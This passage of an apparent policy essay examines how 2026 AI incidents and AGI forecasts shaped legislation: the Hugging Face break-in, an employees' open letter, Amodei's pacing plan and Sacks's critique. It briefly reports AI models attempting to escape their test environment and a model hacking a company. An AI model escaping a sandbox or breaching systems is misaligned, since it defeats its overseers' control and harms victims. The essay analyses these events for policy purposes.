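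The total overstates the severity because it includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers tried to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the cases had no known victims. In one experiment, where the task was impossible without escaping the testing environment, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce more than 10,000 attempts. But the Hugging Face break-in did have victims, and it was alarming regardless of any AGI forecast.

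On 3 September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the incidents a "warning shot". The EU began questioning the companies under its existing powers and renewed its push for a global agreement. Uuk relays a Financial Times report in which the Commission's Henna Virkkunen cited the Hugging Face hack as the kind of international incident likely to recur.

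The federal government did much less. Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI companies, complained in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that by 26 September the Trump administration had opened no investigation and made no statement. Three days later the administration responded with the voluntary accord. At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since company leaders first called for a slowdown. They overlooked California's suit against OpenAI, but they were right that Congress had passed no new laws.

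Eleven weeks is also very little time for a legislature to pass a law. The EU needed more than seven months to adopt the Omnibus, even on a fast track. Illinois had enacted SB 315 two weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, so the disclosure cannot explain that law. The incidents led governments to use existing powers, and it is too early to say whether the incidents will also lead to new statutes.

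### Forecasts and visible events

In 2024, supporters of mandatory testing had to rely on the forecast that some future model might learn to hack, but in September 2026 they could point to a company that a model had hacked. That incident would still support the case for testing if AGI failed to arrive by 2030.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He argued that laws written then could easily have been both useless and burdensome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 he wanted testing to be mandatory because of the progress that Mythos represented.

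Opponents can read this as an admission that the early warnings were premature. A legislature that waits for visible harm will also regulate too late if the first serious harm is a catastrophe. Incidents can lose political force too. By September, some people at OpenAI already regarded the Hugging Face hack as a one-off.

### The employees' letter

A week after the Hugging Face disclosure, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. The full text appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

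The letter's signatories wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" that development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This made the letter easier to sign. It also makes the letter harder to discredit if the acceleration comes later than forecast, since preparing for it would still be useful.

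By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The signatories said government help was needed because "intense competitive pressure" stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The people who expect AGI soonest were thus describing the two-government game as insiders.

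### Amodei's November plan and Sacks's reply

Amodei set out a plan for legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A "speed limit" would apply to AI that improves itself. VandeHei and Allen describe a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.
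- Government would help to set the pace at the frontier, with authority to block training or releases.

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself.

The case for the speed limit still depends partly on a prediction, because nobody has yet seen AI build its successors without people. But the 90-day wait would apply to each new model rather than on fixed dates, so it would be a small burden if progress slowed and companies released models every two years.

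Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from smaller ones. He wrote that the duties were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He was right about fixed costs, as the estimates for the AI Act's high-risk rules showed. A revenue threshold like SB 53's $500 million would solve most of that problem for small developers, but it would do less to address the suspicion that Anthropic has an interest in slowing its competitors. Karpf, who wants the industry regulated, had noted in September that the company calling for a slower race was winning it (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

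That suspicion can damage a law even when no forecast has failed. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a political liability. Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also called for limits on the same day as Amodei's plan, yet *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Laws that depend on company leaders' warnings are also judged by those leaders' reputations, including the charge that they say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to say another.

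### How short timelines feed rivalry

A 90-day wait is about 1 percent of the time remaining if AGI arrives in 2050, and about 12 percent if it arrives in two years. If the first country to build AGI also wins a lasting advantage, each day of delay looks like a greater loss. A larger prize has the same effect in the safety-race model. OpenAI's Alex Zhao, who signed the July letter, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

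Amodei wants to slow AI development because progress is so fast, but he rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan therefore combines slower development at home with export controls and talks with China. An official who accepted his timeline but doubted that China would cooperate could instead decide to remove the domestic limits on speed.

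Longer timelines might make an AI race less desperate, but they did not make American officials talk about it any less in 2025. Order 14365 described a race for supremacy in December 2025, when forecasters were pushing back their dates for AGI. Sacks presented the slowdown as good news for America's position.

### Dates that have not yet passed

Two years of data can show how governments behave when forecasts change, but not how laws fare after a well-known forecast date has passed. The year 2027 has not begun, Kokotajlo's January 2026 median is four years away, and the expert panel's is more than two decades away. Anthropic told the White House in early 2025 to expect very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, so its prediction is among the first to come due. AI has advanced so fast over the past year that few people would call that prediction a plain failure.

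The series also tracks only a handful of forecasters, and nobody recorded what legislators themselves believed about AGI before each vote. A senator who never took forecasts of AGI by 2027 seriously would have no reason to change position when Kokotajlo revised his forecast.

People may disagree about whether the forecasts failed even after the dates pass. By the end of 2030, AI might be proving major theorems and writing nearly all software while still doing worse than a good accountant or lawyer at parts of their jobs. That would not meet the panel's definition of AGI. An opponent of SB 53 could then argue that the forecasts were wrong, while a supporter could cite what the same systems can do as the reason for the law.
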